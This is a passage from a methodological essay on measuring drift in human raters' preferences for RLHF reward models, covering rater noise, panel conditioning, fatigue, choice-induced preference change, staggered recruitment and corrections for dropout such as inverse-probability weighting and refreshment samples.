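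When a rater has given few answers, the model pulls the estimate of that rater's slope towards the group average. This prevents a couple of slips from looking like a large change in preference, but it also makes real changes in a few raters easy to miss. A straight line is a poor description of someone who switches abruptly in, say, the third session. The slope doesn't show what caused the change, since practice and fatigue can produce one too.

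### What can go wrong

Raters may remember their earlier answers. Suppose that nobody's preference changes, but that on a quarter of the repeats within a session the rater recognises the comparison and copies the first answer. Disagreement within the session falls from 18% to 13.5%. A week later the raters have forgotten their answers, and disagreement is 18% again. An analyst who took 13.5% as the noise would conclude that 6% of the raters had switched. Memory that lasts between sessions instead hides real drift. Kiley and Vaisey consider the related possibility that people who have changed their minds repeat an earlier answer to appear consistent.

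Noise also varies between people and questions. *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (1991) found that older respondents and those with less schooling gave the least reliable answers. Such differences matter little if the same raters judge the same items after every interval and the noisier raters are no more likely to really change their preferences. But if raters repeat the close comparisons within the session and the easy ones a week later, the reversal rates at the two intervals can't be compared.

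Changes in the amount of noise are more troublesome. If raters grow careless and their error rate rises from 10% to 15%, their early and late answers will differ 22% of the time even if their preferences don't change, almost as often as after four sessions of drift. Repeating questions within the late session would reveal the problem, because the raters' two answers would differ 25.5% of the time.

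Raters may also differ in how readily they switch. Suppose that 10% of raters switch with probability 0.2 per session and the rest never do. The average switching rate is still 2%, but the three-wave calculation gives 1.25% and slightly overestimates the error rate. The calculation assumes that a rater's next preference depends only on the current one, which is false here because someone who has switched before is more likely to switch again. *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use* warns that when this assumption fails, the standard panel model can underestimate reliability and overestimate stability.

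A change in how raters read the question is the hardest thing to tell from a change of preference. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If each rater keeps to one reading, their answers will be consistent, so repeating the question won't reveal that they are judging different things. If a rater moves from one reading to another, the answers change and stay changed, as they would if the rater's preferences had drifted, although the rater may want the same things from an AI as before.

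Similarly, in the General Social Survey, confidence in the leaders of the executive branch had the highest φ of any item. It was 0.95 in the panel where a new president took office between the first two waves, and 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within one administration. The question's wording stayed the same, but in the first panel the president people were judging had changed.

In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) suspects that even experts change how they interpret their own categories. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each a label such as "exchange" or "disruption", repeating the task three times with five weeks to ten months between runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between runs was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity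 can't explain the difference. But the expert never repeated a myth after a short gap, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement came from reinterpretation and how much was ordinary noise.

Researchers can check whether a rater is reading the replies differently by asking narrower questions alongside the main one. If the rater still finds one reply more informative and the other more supportive, but now calls the supportive one more helpful, they see the replies as before but weigh those qualities differently. Asking what "helpful" means to them could then show whether they have reinterpreted the word or now want something different.

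### A small audit with hidden repeats

In October 2026, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues used hidden repeats to check their own labelling for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two of the researchers each read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing and marked each one as annoying, legitimate or unsure. They worked in two batches, and in each batch 40 items from early in a person's sequence reappeared later under new identifiers, for a total of 80 repeats per person.

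The first annotator gave 61 of the 80 items (76%) the same label as before, and the second did so for 67 (84%). Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first annotator changed three items to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. The second changed two to "annoying" and none from it.

Zamaraeva and colleagues used McNemar's test to see whether the annotators were becoming more easily annoyed. The test uses only the items that changed and measures whether the changes lean in one direction more than coin tosses would. The exact p-values were 1 and 0.5, so there was no evidence of a shift. But the second annotator had only two changes, and two coin tosses land on the same side half the time. Even when all the changes go in the same direction, a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six of them. The test also detects only a net shift. If 20 items had moved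 into "annoying" and 20 out of it, the p-value would still be 1.

The hidden repeats also could not detect a change between batches, because each item was repeated within the same batch. The second annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. A trend across the whole sequence had a p-value of 0.07, so the rise may be chance. Repeating some items from the first batch in the second would have tested directly for a change.

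### How many raters and repeats?

The audit was far too small to detect the drift in the worked example. The table gives the rough sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting that drift at the 5% significance level, using a test that compares the disagreement rate across sessions with the 18% rate within a session.

| Sessions between answers | Preference differs | Answers differ | Pairs of answers needed at each gap | Raters needed, with ten items each |
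|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 19.3% | 14,500 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 20.5% | 3,900 | 560 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 22.8% | 1,100 | 160 |

The last column adjusts for similarity among answers from the same person. An assumed correlation of 0.05 within raters raises the required number of pairs by 45%. A stronger correlation would require more raters.

Waiting longer is the easiest improvement. Widening the gap from one session to four makes the difference almost four times as large and cuts the required sample by a factor of 13. Repeating pairs within a session also helps. Without these repeats, a three-wave study has to distinguish 19.3% from 20.5%, which takes roughly 16,600 pairs at each gap. Noisy items increase the required sample. If raters err 20% of the time, the four-session comparison needs about 4,700 pairs, more than four times as many. The larger kidney panel produced over 7,000 pairs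 within sessions, so its data may already be enough for a useful test.

These numbers are for detecting drift in a group. To find out which raters have changed, researchers need several items that depend on the same preference, such as ten pairs of one short and one long reply. If a rater's taste for short replies reverses, about eight of the ten answers should change, compared with about two for a rater whose taste stays the same. Counting anyone who changes six or more answers as a switcher would catch 98% of switchers and wrongly include 0.4% of the others. After four sessions with 1,000 raters, this rule would identify 74 of the 75 who had switched, along with three or four who hadn't. The method works only if the ten answers do depend on one preference and their errors are independent.

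## How does rating change the rater?

Suppose a rater has judged chatbot replies for six months, and on repeated items shows a lasting shift from choosing long replies to choosing short ones. The rater may now prefer shorter replies, but practice, tiredness or instructions received during those months could also have changed their answers.

Survey researchers use the term "panel conditioning" when answering questions in one wave of a survey changes how people answer in the next. The questions may make people think about a subject they had ignored, or people may learn how the questionnaire works. Respondents sometimes give false answers to shorten a survey, for instance when a "yes" would bring up further questions. Likewise, a rater who finds that "much better" opens a box for a written explanation could learn to choose "slightly better" instead.

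### Five processes and their predictions

Raters may become more skilled at spotting faults. They may also settle on a simpler rule, such as picking the reply with more headings. In the kidney panel, raters with stable answers came to rely more on a single feature. Fatigue may make raters careless. They may absorb the standards in the guidelines, so that someone who dislikes disclaimers comes to choose cautious replies automatically. Choosing a reply may also make it more attractive to them.

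| Process | Repeats within a session | After a week off | Distinctive sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better skill | More consistent | Change remains | More correct answers where facts can be checked |
| Simpler rule | More consistent | Change usually remains | Mistakes on pairs where the shortcut misleads |
| Fatigue | Less consistent, unless the rater falls back on one habit | Change fades | Answers worsen during a session and recover by the next |
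| Guidelines' standards | More consistent | Change remains | Raters with different guidelines drift apart |
| Choosing | More consistent on pairs already judged | Change may remain | No change for replies the rater only read |

The table leaves out speed because raters could get faster under any of the five. Consistency isn't a much better guide, since a rater who judges responses by counting headings can be perfectly consistent.

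### The same texts, three weeks later

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar et al., 2026) followed 25 annotators as they labelled AI-written dialogues over four weeks. In each dialogue, someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten of the annotators were psychologists or communication experts, and the other fifteen were adolescents, parents or teachers. They marked which of 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, appeared in each dialogue, and described the intentions, reactions and consequences in their own words. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the fourth.

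The average time per text fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, and the annotators grew more certain of their answers. They applied almost the same total number of technique labels (1,821, then 1,816), but on average they repeated only 65% of their original labels for a technique. The experts' chance-corrected agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.51, and the non-experts' was 0.39. Nobody labelled a text twice in the same week, so we can't tell how much of this disagreement was ordinary noise.

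Experts went from listing 2.3 consequences per text to listing 3.3, while non-experts stayed at about 2.5. Agreement rose slightly among experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and stayed flat among non-experts. Annotators also used the broad label "liking" a quarter less often and the more specific "labeling" almost 50% more often. Markiewicz and colleagues take these changes as a sign of growing competence, especially among people who already knew the field.

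To test whether the later labels were better and not just different, the researchers used them as examples for language models. They showed one model 30 labelled examples and asked it to label the texts from the middle two weeks. Its overlap with the annotators' labels was 0.521 with examples from the first round and 0.536 with examples from the last. The gain is small and may have another cause. After the first round, the researchers held a calibration session to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings. The annotators labelled both the middle texts and the last round after this session, so the later examples may have helped only because they followed the same conventions as the test labels. The gain also disappeared when the researchers accepted any label that two of the five annotators had chosen, instead of requiring three.

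The annotators may also have been tired by the end, since their score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 50.8 to 60.6. Their score for their own performance fell, and Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the annotators had learned enough to notice their mistakes. But on the usual form of this questionnaire, a low score on that item means success, so the drop may mean that the annotators thought they were doing better, depending on how the researchers coded it.

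### When agreement falls

In a second project, agreement fell as the raters gained experience. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students, all native speakers of Setswana, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, that means two students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end.

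Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that the students were labelling on autopilot. Runs of identical labels grew from an average of 1.4 to 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, mostly because of two of the three students. However, runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If a careful annotator labels tweets in random order, the average run is

1 / (1 − Σp²),

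where the p's are the shares of each label. For the final mix of labels in this corpus, that is about 1.6. For a mix of 60% neutral, 33% negative and 7% positive, it is 1.9. A run of 1.9 is therefore a sign of inattention only if the mix of labels can't account for it.

Speed doesn't explain the decline in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, and they spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

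The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, 0.80 for gaps of up to a day, and 0.65 for longer gaps. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same moment share a context and have similar energy. But a person's standards are unlikely to shift much within an hour, and many of these tweets were hard to classify as negative or neutral. Such near-perfect agreement could also mean that the students were sitting together and talking, which they could do even though the software hid their labels from each other.

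The university calendar is another possible explanation. The first three batches fell in ordinary teaching weeks in March. The sharpest drop came in the fifth, when students had many tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh ran into the period when they were preparing for the end of the semester. By then the students were labelling the same tweet more than 20 days apart on average. No new students started in the week of the deadlines, so we don't know whether newcomers would have done just as badly.

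### What the rater saw just before

Some changes last only a few minutes. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in three datasets that an item's label depended on the items before it. A poor item could push the next score either up or down. In 2024, Beck and colleagues also reported order effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), one annotator reported that after several very subjective texts in a row, they felt they had begun to look for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. If each rater sees the items in a different random order, such effects mostly add noise, including to repeated items, which have new neighbours the second time. A fixed order is worse because everybody may underrate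 an ordinary reply that always follows a brilliant one.

Gailit and colleagues also found a large rise in agreement that may reflect how they selected the texts rather than learning. Two annotators rated 250 texts for subjectivity a second time, four months after the first, and the correlation between their scores rose from below 0.25 to 0.68. But the researchers had picked 220 of the texts because the original scores differed widely. Some of those differences must have come from slips, which seldom recur on the same text, so agreement would have improved even if nobody had learned anything. The same two people's first scores had correlated at 0.63 on the full set of 1,000 texts, so agreement on the selected texts may simply have returned to its normal level.

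### Strain that pushes in one direction

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters under sustained strain come to favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort and postpone practical advice. This hypothesis is still untested.

Their most direct prediction is that a rater's liking for such replies rises steadily with the amount of distressing material they have handled. Outsiders can't test this because the companies hold the records. Even with the records, a simple correlation wouldn't show that the material caused the change, since raters also gain practice and familiarity with the guidelines as they handle more of it. A company could separate these effects by giving raters the same amount of work and randomly choosing who receives the distressing prompts.

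Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing the finished models instead. Their audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five replies to each. Software then measures, for example, how early a reply validates the user's feelings and how much it validates compared with how much it redirects. If strained raters shaped the model, this validating style should appear mostly in replies to distressed users, whereas training for general warmth should increase it in all replies.

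The planned pilot compares three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B. This model is an odd choice for studying rater fatigue, because another AI model, GPT-4o, rated the newly generated comparisons used in its preference training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the pilot tests only whether their measures work and can't show that raters' states caused any effect.

### Teaching people how to prefer

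The clearest evidence that instruction changes choices comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, in which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues deliberately changed people's choices. They taught participants a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. Everyone learned the same point values, so the researchers could change how people judged a path without changing what counted as success.

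A rater can judge a path by its partial return, which is the points earned along it, or by its regret, which is how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones. The two measures can lead to very different choices. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. Path A goes three squares the wrong way and collects two coins, for −1 point. Path B goes three squares towards the goal, for −3. A's partial return is 2 points higher, so under the Bradley-Terry model a rater who judges by partial return picks A 88% of the time. But after A the best possible total is −1 + 50 − 9 = 40, a regret of 4, while B has no regret. A rater who judges by regret picks A only 2% of the time.

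Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten people to judge by points earned and ten to judge by regret, with practice and feedback, and had each person judge 50 pairs. Compared with ten untrained people, both groups clearly moved towards the method they had learned. In a follow-up, new participants learned a method in the delivery game and then judged paths in a different game with a spaceship. Those trained on points earned kept using that method, but those trained on regret chose no differently from untrained people. The training had perhaps tired them, since they reported more trouble focusing. There was also less room for a shift, because untrained people already judged largely by regret.

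Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" also moved choices slightly towards the path that earned more points. All of these groups were small, and the significance tests compare individual judgements rather than people, so they overstate how certain the results are.

If the effect of such training lasts, it would appear as preference drift in a panel, even though a coin would still be worth one point to these raters.

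### Does choosing change what people like?

Psychologists have claimed since the 1950s that after people choose between options, they tend to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less (Lee and Holyoak, 2024). In the classic experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something attractive, which people relieve by changing their opinion of it.

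Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that this experiment would give the same result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a rater's true scores for two replies are 8 and 6, but noise leads them to rate both at 7. They will probably choose the reply they like more. The best guess for their second ratings is 8 and 6, so the chosen reply would rise by a point and the rejected one would fall by a point. The gap existed before the choice, which only revealed which reply the rater preferred.

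Chen and Risen's clearest example is an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom on four-year-olds. The children chose between two items they had liked equally, and then between the rejected item and a third. They picked the rejected item 37% of the time, and the experimenters took a rate below 50% as a sign that rejecting the item had lowered its value. But children with fixed preferences should pick it about 33% of the time. If the items are apple, banana and cherry, a child who picks apple over banana probably ranks them apple-banana-cherry, apple-cherry-banana or cherry-apple-banana. Only the first of these rankings puts banana above cherry.

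Chen and Risen also offered a general proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is mathematically incorrect as stated, although it holds in a particular case. There is still other evidence against the classic experiment. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings. The simulated ratings spread apart after hard choices and hardly at all after easy ones, which is the pattern dissonance theory predicts.

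Chen and Risen addressed this by varying when participants made their choice. Everyone ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, but some chose before the second ranking and others after it. The rankings of the two prints spread apart even among people who had not yet chosen, so only the *extra* spread among those who chose earlier can count as an effect of choosing. There was no extra spread in the first experiment and a little (p = 0.06) in a second, which made the choice feel more important.

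Later work suggests that a real but smaller effect remains. Izuma and Murayama combined four results from better-controlled designs and got an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the classic experiments. In one of the four, people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown only nonsense letters. They still came to prefer the places they thought they had picked. Johansson et al. (2013) used a trick called choice blindness, presenting people with faces they had rejected as if they had chosen them, and found that those faces could become more attractive to them. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), a larger review of the improved designs, reached the conclusion in its title.

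The effect may be weaker still for raters, who choose between replies they will never use. If it does occur, it would strengthen existing preferences without reversing any, and that alone can shift a reward model. In the earlier example, 66 of 100 raters prefer short replies and everyone answers against their preference 18% of the time, so short replies win about 60% of the choices. If choosing strengthens people's preferences until they answer against them only 10% of the time, short replies win 63%, and the fitted gap grows from 0.41 to 0.52. Improved rating skill could produce the same numbers. To distinguish the two explanations, a developer could use Chen and Risen's design, in which some raters choose before scoring the replies a second time and others choose after.

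### Tenure and the calendar

In both annotation projects, all the annotators started at the same time, so they all gained experience as the project went on. The data therefore can't separate the effect of experience from that of events such as a deadline or a calibration session. For a company's raters, those events might include new guidelines, a new chatbot or a change in public opinion.

Staggered start dates can separate the two, provided that chance decides who starts when. Suppose that a company recruits one pool of raters, assigns them at random to start in January or April, and records how often they choose the shorter reply:

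| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January starters | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| April starters | | 54% | 64% |

Both groups rise by 10 points per quarter. Following individuals over time doesn't reveal the cause, but comparing the groups does. In April, raters with three months' experience are 6 points above new raters. The date is the same for both, so this difference is the effect of tenure. New raters in April are 4 points above new raters in January. Neither group has any experience, so this difference is the effect of the date.

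Random assignment matters as much as the staggering. Let rater i start in quarter sᵢ with a personal level uᵢ, and let preferences rise by a for each quarter of tenure and by c for each calendar quarter. At time t the preference is

uᵢ + a(t − sᵢ) + ct = (uᵢ − a·sᵢ) + (a + c)t.

Each rater's trend gives only the sum of the tenure and calendar effects, a + c. Separating them requires comparing raters' levels, which also depend on taste. If the April group had come from another agency, whose members were 6 points less keen on short replies, a calendar effect of 10 points per quarter and no tenure effect would produce the same table. Randomisation makes such a difference between the groups unlikely.

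The company would need about 390 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point gap in April, assuming ten comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.3 between answers from the same rater. Giving both groups a short test in January, before anyone starts, would reduce that number because the company could compare changes instead of levels. However, the test would give the April starters a little practice too early.

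The company also has to set the workload. If raters choose their own hours, those who like the work will have the most tenure on a given date, and their tastes may have differed from other raters' all along.

### When is a learned judgement better evidence?

If a staggered design shows that tenure itself changes ratings, and experienced raters reject a type of reply that newcomers like, a developer has to decide which group to believe.

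If the experienced raters have learned to spot invented references, their judgement is better evidence of what the newcomers want too, because people who ask for references generally want real ones. A developer can check this by telling a group of newcomers which references are invented. If they then choose as the experienced raters do, newcomers had been choosing differently because they lacked that information. If they still choose differently, the experienced raters have learned something else, possibly the taste of whoever wrote the guidelines. The developer can test that by randomly assigning new raters to different guidelines and giving them all the same amount of practice. Anything that all the groups learn can't come from the parts of the guidelines that differ.

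The kind of task also matters. When Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators moved from "liking" to "labeling", they may have been applying the project's definitions more accurately, and in that task the definitions determine the right answer. In a preference task, the developer is trying to measure the rater's own view, so closer agreement with the guidelines could mean the measurement has got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. Raters who have read a long list of the developer's norms have more reason to do this.

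Still, instructions can make choices reveal more about what people value. In the grid game, an algorithm that assumed people were judging by regret more often learned to drive well from people trained to judge that way, because the assumption matched how they chose. But training can also make choices less revealing. When people in the original game learned to judge by points earned, the algorithm did worse, even though they followed the method closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the method itself, since the points earned on short paths may not be enough to work out what each part of the game is worth.

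It therefore makes sense to ask experienced raters both which reply better fits the guidelines and which they would want for themselves. If the answers differ, the guidelines haven't replaced the rater's own preference. If they match, the rater may have come to agree with the guidelines or may have stopped noticing the difference. Their behaviour outside the job is better evidence of which has happened. Some of the annotators Markiewicz and colleagues interviewed said they had begun to notice manipulation in everyday conversation and had talked about it with their children or friends, which nobody had instructed them to do.

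## What happens to the results when raters drop out?

A company that compares new recruits with raters who have worked for three months can only test the raters who are still there. If the raters whose preferences changed are the ones who quit, even a well-designed panel will underestimate the change.

Two recent panels differ greatly in the share of people they kept. Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people to choose between kidney patients in up to five sessions. Of these, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, 318 in at least four, and 132 in all five. All their published results on stability come from the 404, a third of those who passed. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks.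 Of the 1,996 people who completed at least one of these sessions, 1,820 (91%) reached the last one.

Raters earned $12 an hour in the kidney panel and £12 in the chatbot panel, which is slightly more. Kirk and colleagues also paid bonuses for completed weeks and let people miss one session a week. Only 79% attended every session, so a stricter rule would have lost the rest. But recruitment may have mattered as much as pay or the attendance rule. In a companion study that drew on the same pool of people, participants talked to the chatbot once and heard nothing for a month, and 86.5% still came back. Neither team varied pay at random, so we don't know how much it contributed.

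Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions of the chatbot and found no difference in drop-out between the groups. This is reassuring, but the people who remained in each group may still not be comparable. For example, people who dislike warmth could leave the warm chatbot while the same number who like warmth leave the cold one. Each week also included a task in which participants discussed whether they would carry on with the study, so the conversations may have affected who stayed.

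### Why people leave

Let R be 1 if a rater returns for the second wave, and let C be 1 if the rater's preference has changed. Both are 0 otherwise. Let X be everything the researcher recorded at the first wave.

Sometimes raters drop out for reasons unrelated to their preferences, such as moving house or losing their internet connection. The panel shrinks, but the raters who return still represent the original group. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random".

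Sometimes drop-out is related to preferences, but only through recorded facts. Suppose raters who contradicted themselves at the first wave are more likely both to leave and to change their minds, but among raters with the same first-wave record, those who leave are as likely to change their minds as those who return. Then P(R = 1 | X, C) = P(R = 1 | X). This is usually called "missing at random", although the drop-out isn't random in the everyday sense.

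Sometimes raters leave because their preferences have changed, which makes their data "not missing at random." A rater who has come to dislike long replies may get bored with reading them and quit. The raters who return will then be less likely to have changed than those who left, even among people with identical records.

Si (2015) points out in *Bayesian Latent Pattern Mixture Models for Handling Attrition in Panel Studies* that a panel alone can't show which case applies. A researcher would also need the answers that the leavers never gave.

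### Weighting the people who return

A hypothetical study starts with 500 settled raters and 500 unsettled ones. By the second wave, 5% of the settled raters and 25% of the unsettled ones have changed their preference, which is 150 people, or 15% of all raters. But only 40% of the unsettled raters return for it, compared with 80% of the settled ones.

| | Raters | Return | Changed, among those who return | Weight |
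|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 500 | 400 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Unsettled | 500 | 200 | 50 | 2.5 |

The researcher sees 70 changes among 600 people, or 11.7%. The researcher can correct this by counting each returning rater as more than one person, to stand in for similar people who left. Four in five settled raters came back, so each counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 people. Two in five unsettled raters came back, so each counts as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 people. The weighted number of changes is 20 × 1.25 + 50 × 2.5 = 150 out of 1,000, which is the correct 15%.

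The method is called inverse-probability weighting, and it works for any recorded facts X. Write π(X) for the chance that a rater with record X returns, and give each returning rater the weight 1/π(X). On average,

E[ R·C / π(X) ] = E[ π(X) · P(C = 1 | X) / π(X) ] = E[ P(C = 1 | X) ] = P(C = 1).

The first step replaces the average of R·C with a product of averages, which is valid only if returning and changing are unrelated among raters with the same record. Every kind of rater must also have some chance of returning, because if no one from a group returns, the remaining raters can't represent it.

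If people leave because they changed, the first step fails. Suppose that 200 of the 500 unsettled raters changed, instead of 125, and that a quarter of those 200 returned and half of the other 300 did. Then 50 changed and 150 unchanged raters returned, as in the table. The weighted estimate is still 15%, but the true figure is 22.5%.

Weighting also fails if the researcher didn't record which raters had unsettled preferences. Keswani and colleagues asked about age, race and gender in the first session, but left education, religion and politics until the end of the fifth, so they have those answers only for people who never dropped out. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013) say in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* that demographic facts alone are unlikely to be enough. The kidney data may already contain a better predictor of who drops out. Everybody saw the repeated items twice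 in the first session, so the researchers could check whether people who contradicted themselves that day were less likely to come back, and weight the remaining raters accordingly.

### What the weights do to a reward model

A reward model trained on second-wave comparisons can use the same weights. Instead of adding up the log-probabilities of all choices equally, the developer maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ log σ( r(xᵢⱼ, chosen) − r(xᵢⱼ, rejected) ),

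where i runs over the returning raters, j over each rater's comparisons, and wᵢ = 1/π(Xᵢ). Suppose that at the second wave settled raters choose the short reply 70% of the time and unsettled ones 40% of the time. The 600 returning raters choose it 60% of the time, so an unweighted Bradley-Terry model puts the short reply ahead by 0.41. With the weights, the share falls to 55% and the gap to 0.20. The unweighted model thinks short replies are twice as far ahead as they really are.

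In this example, everybody who returns judges the same number of pairs. If some raters judge more pairs than others, the sum gives them more influence, and dividing wᵢ by rater i's number of comparisons removes the extra influence. The same problem arises when a developer pools data from all the waves. If each of the 1,227 people in the kidney panel completed at least one valid session, then the 404 who stayed for three or more supplied between half and two thirds of all the comparisons, although they were a third of the people.

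Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few people can count heavily toward the result. A common approximation for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw². In the example, that is 1,000² / 1,875, so the 600 returning raters give about as much precision as 533 equally weighted ones, which is a small loss. But if only 4% of the unsettled raters had returned, 20 people would each represent 25, and the 420 returning raters would give only as much precision as 76. The standard error of the estimated change rate would be 4.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 in the original example.

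The analyst can cap the weights at 5, which brings the effective sample size back up to 320 but lowers the estimate from 15% to 8.3%. There is no good way to recover the views of 500 people from 20 of them. A reward model with millions of parameters may also learn the quirks of those 20 raters if their weights are very large.

### Recruiting new people at the second wave

A refreshment sample is a group of new people drawn at a later wave from the same population as the original panel. They haven't had the chance to drop out, so their answers show what the whole population prefers at that point.

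Suppose that 1,000 raters choose between a short and a long reply, and that by the second wave people who prefer the long reply are less likely to stay. Of those who now prefer short, 80% stay, and of those who now prefer long, 40%:

| First wave, then second wave | Everyone | Those who stay |
|---|---|---|
| Short, short | 450 | 360 |
| Short, long | 150 | 60 |
| Long, short | 150 | 120 |
| Long, long | 250 | 100 |
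| Total | 1,000 | 640 |

In the full group, 60% prefer the short reply at both waves. Among those who stay, 66% preferred it at the first wave and 75% at the second, so it looks as if short replies are becoming more popular. A reward model trained on their second-wave answers would give the short reply a lead of 1.10 when it should be 0.41. If a refreshment sample shows that 60% of the population still prefer the short reply, the developer knows something is wrong.

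It is harder to work out how many people changed their minds. The researcher knows what the 360 leavers chose at the first wave (180 short and 180 long) and can find their second-wave preferences by subtraction (120 short and 240 long). But these totals don't show how many leavers preferred short both times. That number could be anywhere from 0 to 120, so between 24% and 48% of all raters may have changed their minds. Without the refreshment sample, the range would be 18% to 54%.

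*Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2001) showed that one further assumption is enough to fill the gap: the chance of staying may depend on the first answer and on the second, but not on the combination of the two. In the simplest version, that chance is one number for the first answer multiplied by another for the second. An analyst can then recover the whole table by raking, which means scaling the rows of the stayers' table to match the first-wave totals, scaling the columns to match the refreshment sample, and repeating until both fit. In the example, every cell is within four people of the truth after two rounds, and the estimated share of raters who changed their answer settles at exactly 30%. *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition* (Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended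 the technique to panels with continuous measurements, such as scores on a slider.

The assumption rules out the case that matters most here, in which raters leave because they changed their minds, since dropout then depends on the combination of their answers. Suppose that raters who switched, in either direction, have a 40% chance of staying, and everybody else has an 80% chance. Of the 680 who stay, 18% have changed, while the true figure is still 30%. Raking also gives 18%, because the refreshment sample hardly differs from the stayers (60% prefer short, against 62%) and so there is almost nothing to correct.

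Deng and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. When the assumption held, their model estimated the link between people's first and second answers at 0.70, its true value. When leaving depended on the combination, the estimate was 0.99, so people's answers looked more stable than they were. They suggest trying a range of values for the effect of the combination and seeing how much the conclusion changes. In the example, assuming switchers were half as likely to stay as other people gives the correct 30%, and assuming they were a third as likely gives 39%. Readers can't determine from the data which assumption is right, but they can judge how believable each one is.

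*Closed-form estimation and inference for panels with attrition and refreshment samples* (Franguridi and Kosenkova, 2024) offers a different assumption that makes the calculation easier. It concerns the chance that people stay if their answers fall at or below given values, and neither assumption implies the other. It still restricts how the two answers together relate to the chance of staying, which we can't check with a refreshment sample.

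Deng and colleagues also applied their model to a real panel on the 2008 US presidential election. By October, 65.0% of the panel said they had given the candidates "a lot" of thought, compared with 72.2% of a refreshment sample of new respondents. People interested in politics usually stay in political panels, but here they seem to have left more often. One possible reason is that the organisers offered more money to people who had been slow to respond, and these people tended to be less interested. A bonus can therefore change who stays as well as how many. But refreshment samples have non-response too, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that uninterested people may have been less willing to start a political survey a month before the election. That would also make the new sample look more interested.

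The new raters also differ from the old ones because they haven't spent months rating. Random staggered starts attribute the gap between experienced and new raters to tenure, while the refreshment method attributes it to drop-out, and the gap alone can't measure both. Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, works out what can be learned when tenure and drop-out may both contribute. For a choice between two replies, the answer is simple. In the first example, 480 of the original 1,000 raters stayed and preferred the short reply. If 60% of newcomers prefer it, drop-out alone could explain the difference between them and the stayers. If only 45% do, we would expect about 450 of the original 1,000 to prefer it, so 480 stayers would be too many for drop-out alone to explain. Unless the excess is due to chance, taking part must have changed some of their answers.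 For numerical scores, *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) shows that an analyst can sometimes separate the two effects, but only by assuming something about the shape of the scores or about who leaves.

Newcomers are even less useful in a study like Kirk and colleagues', which measures how using a particular chatbot for a month affects people, because someone recruited in the fourth week hasn't used it for that long.

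### Modelling the decision to leave

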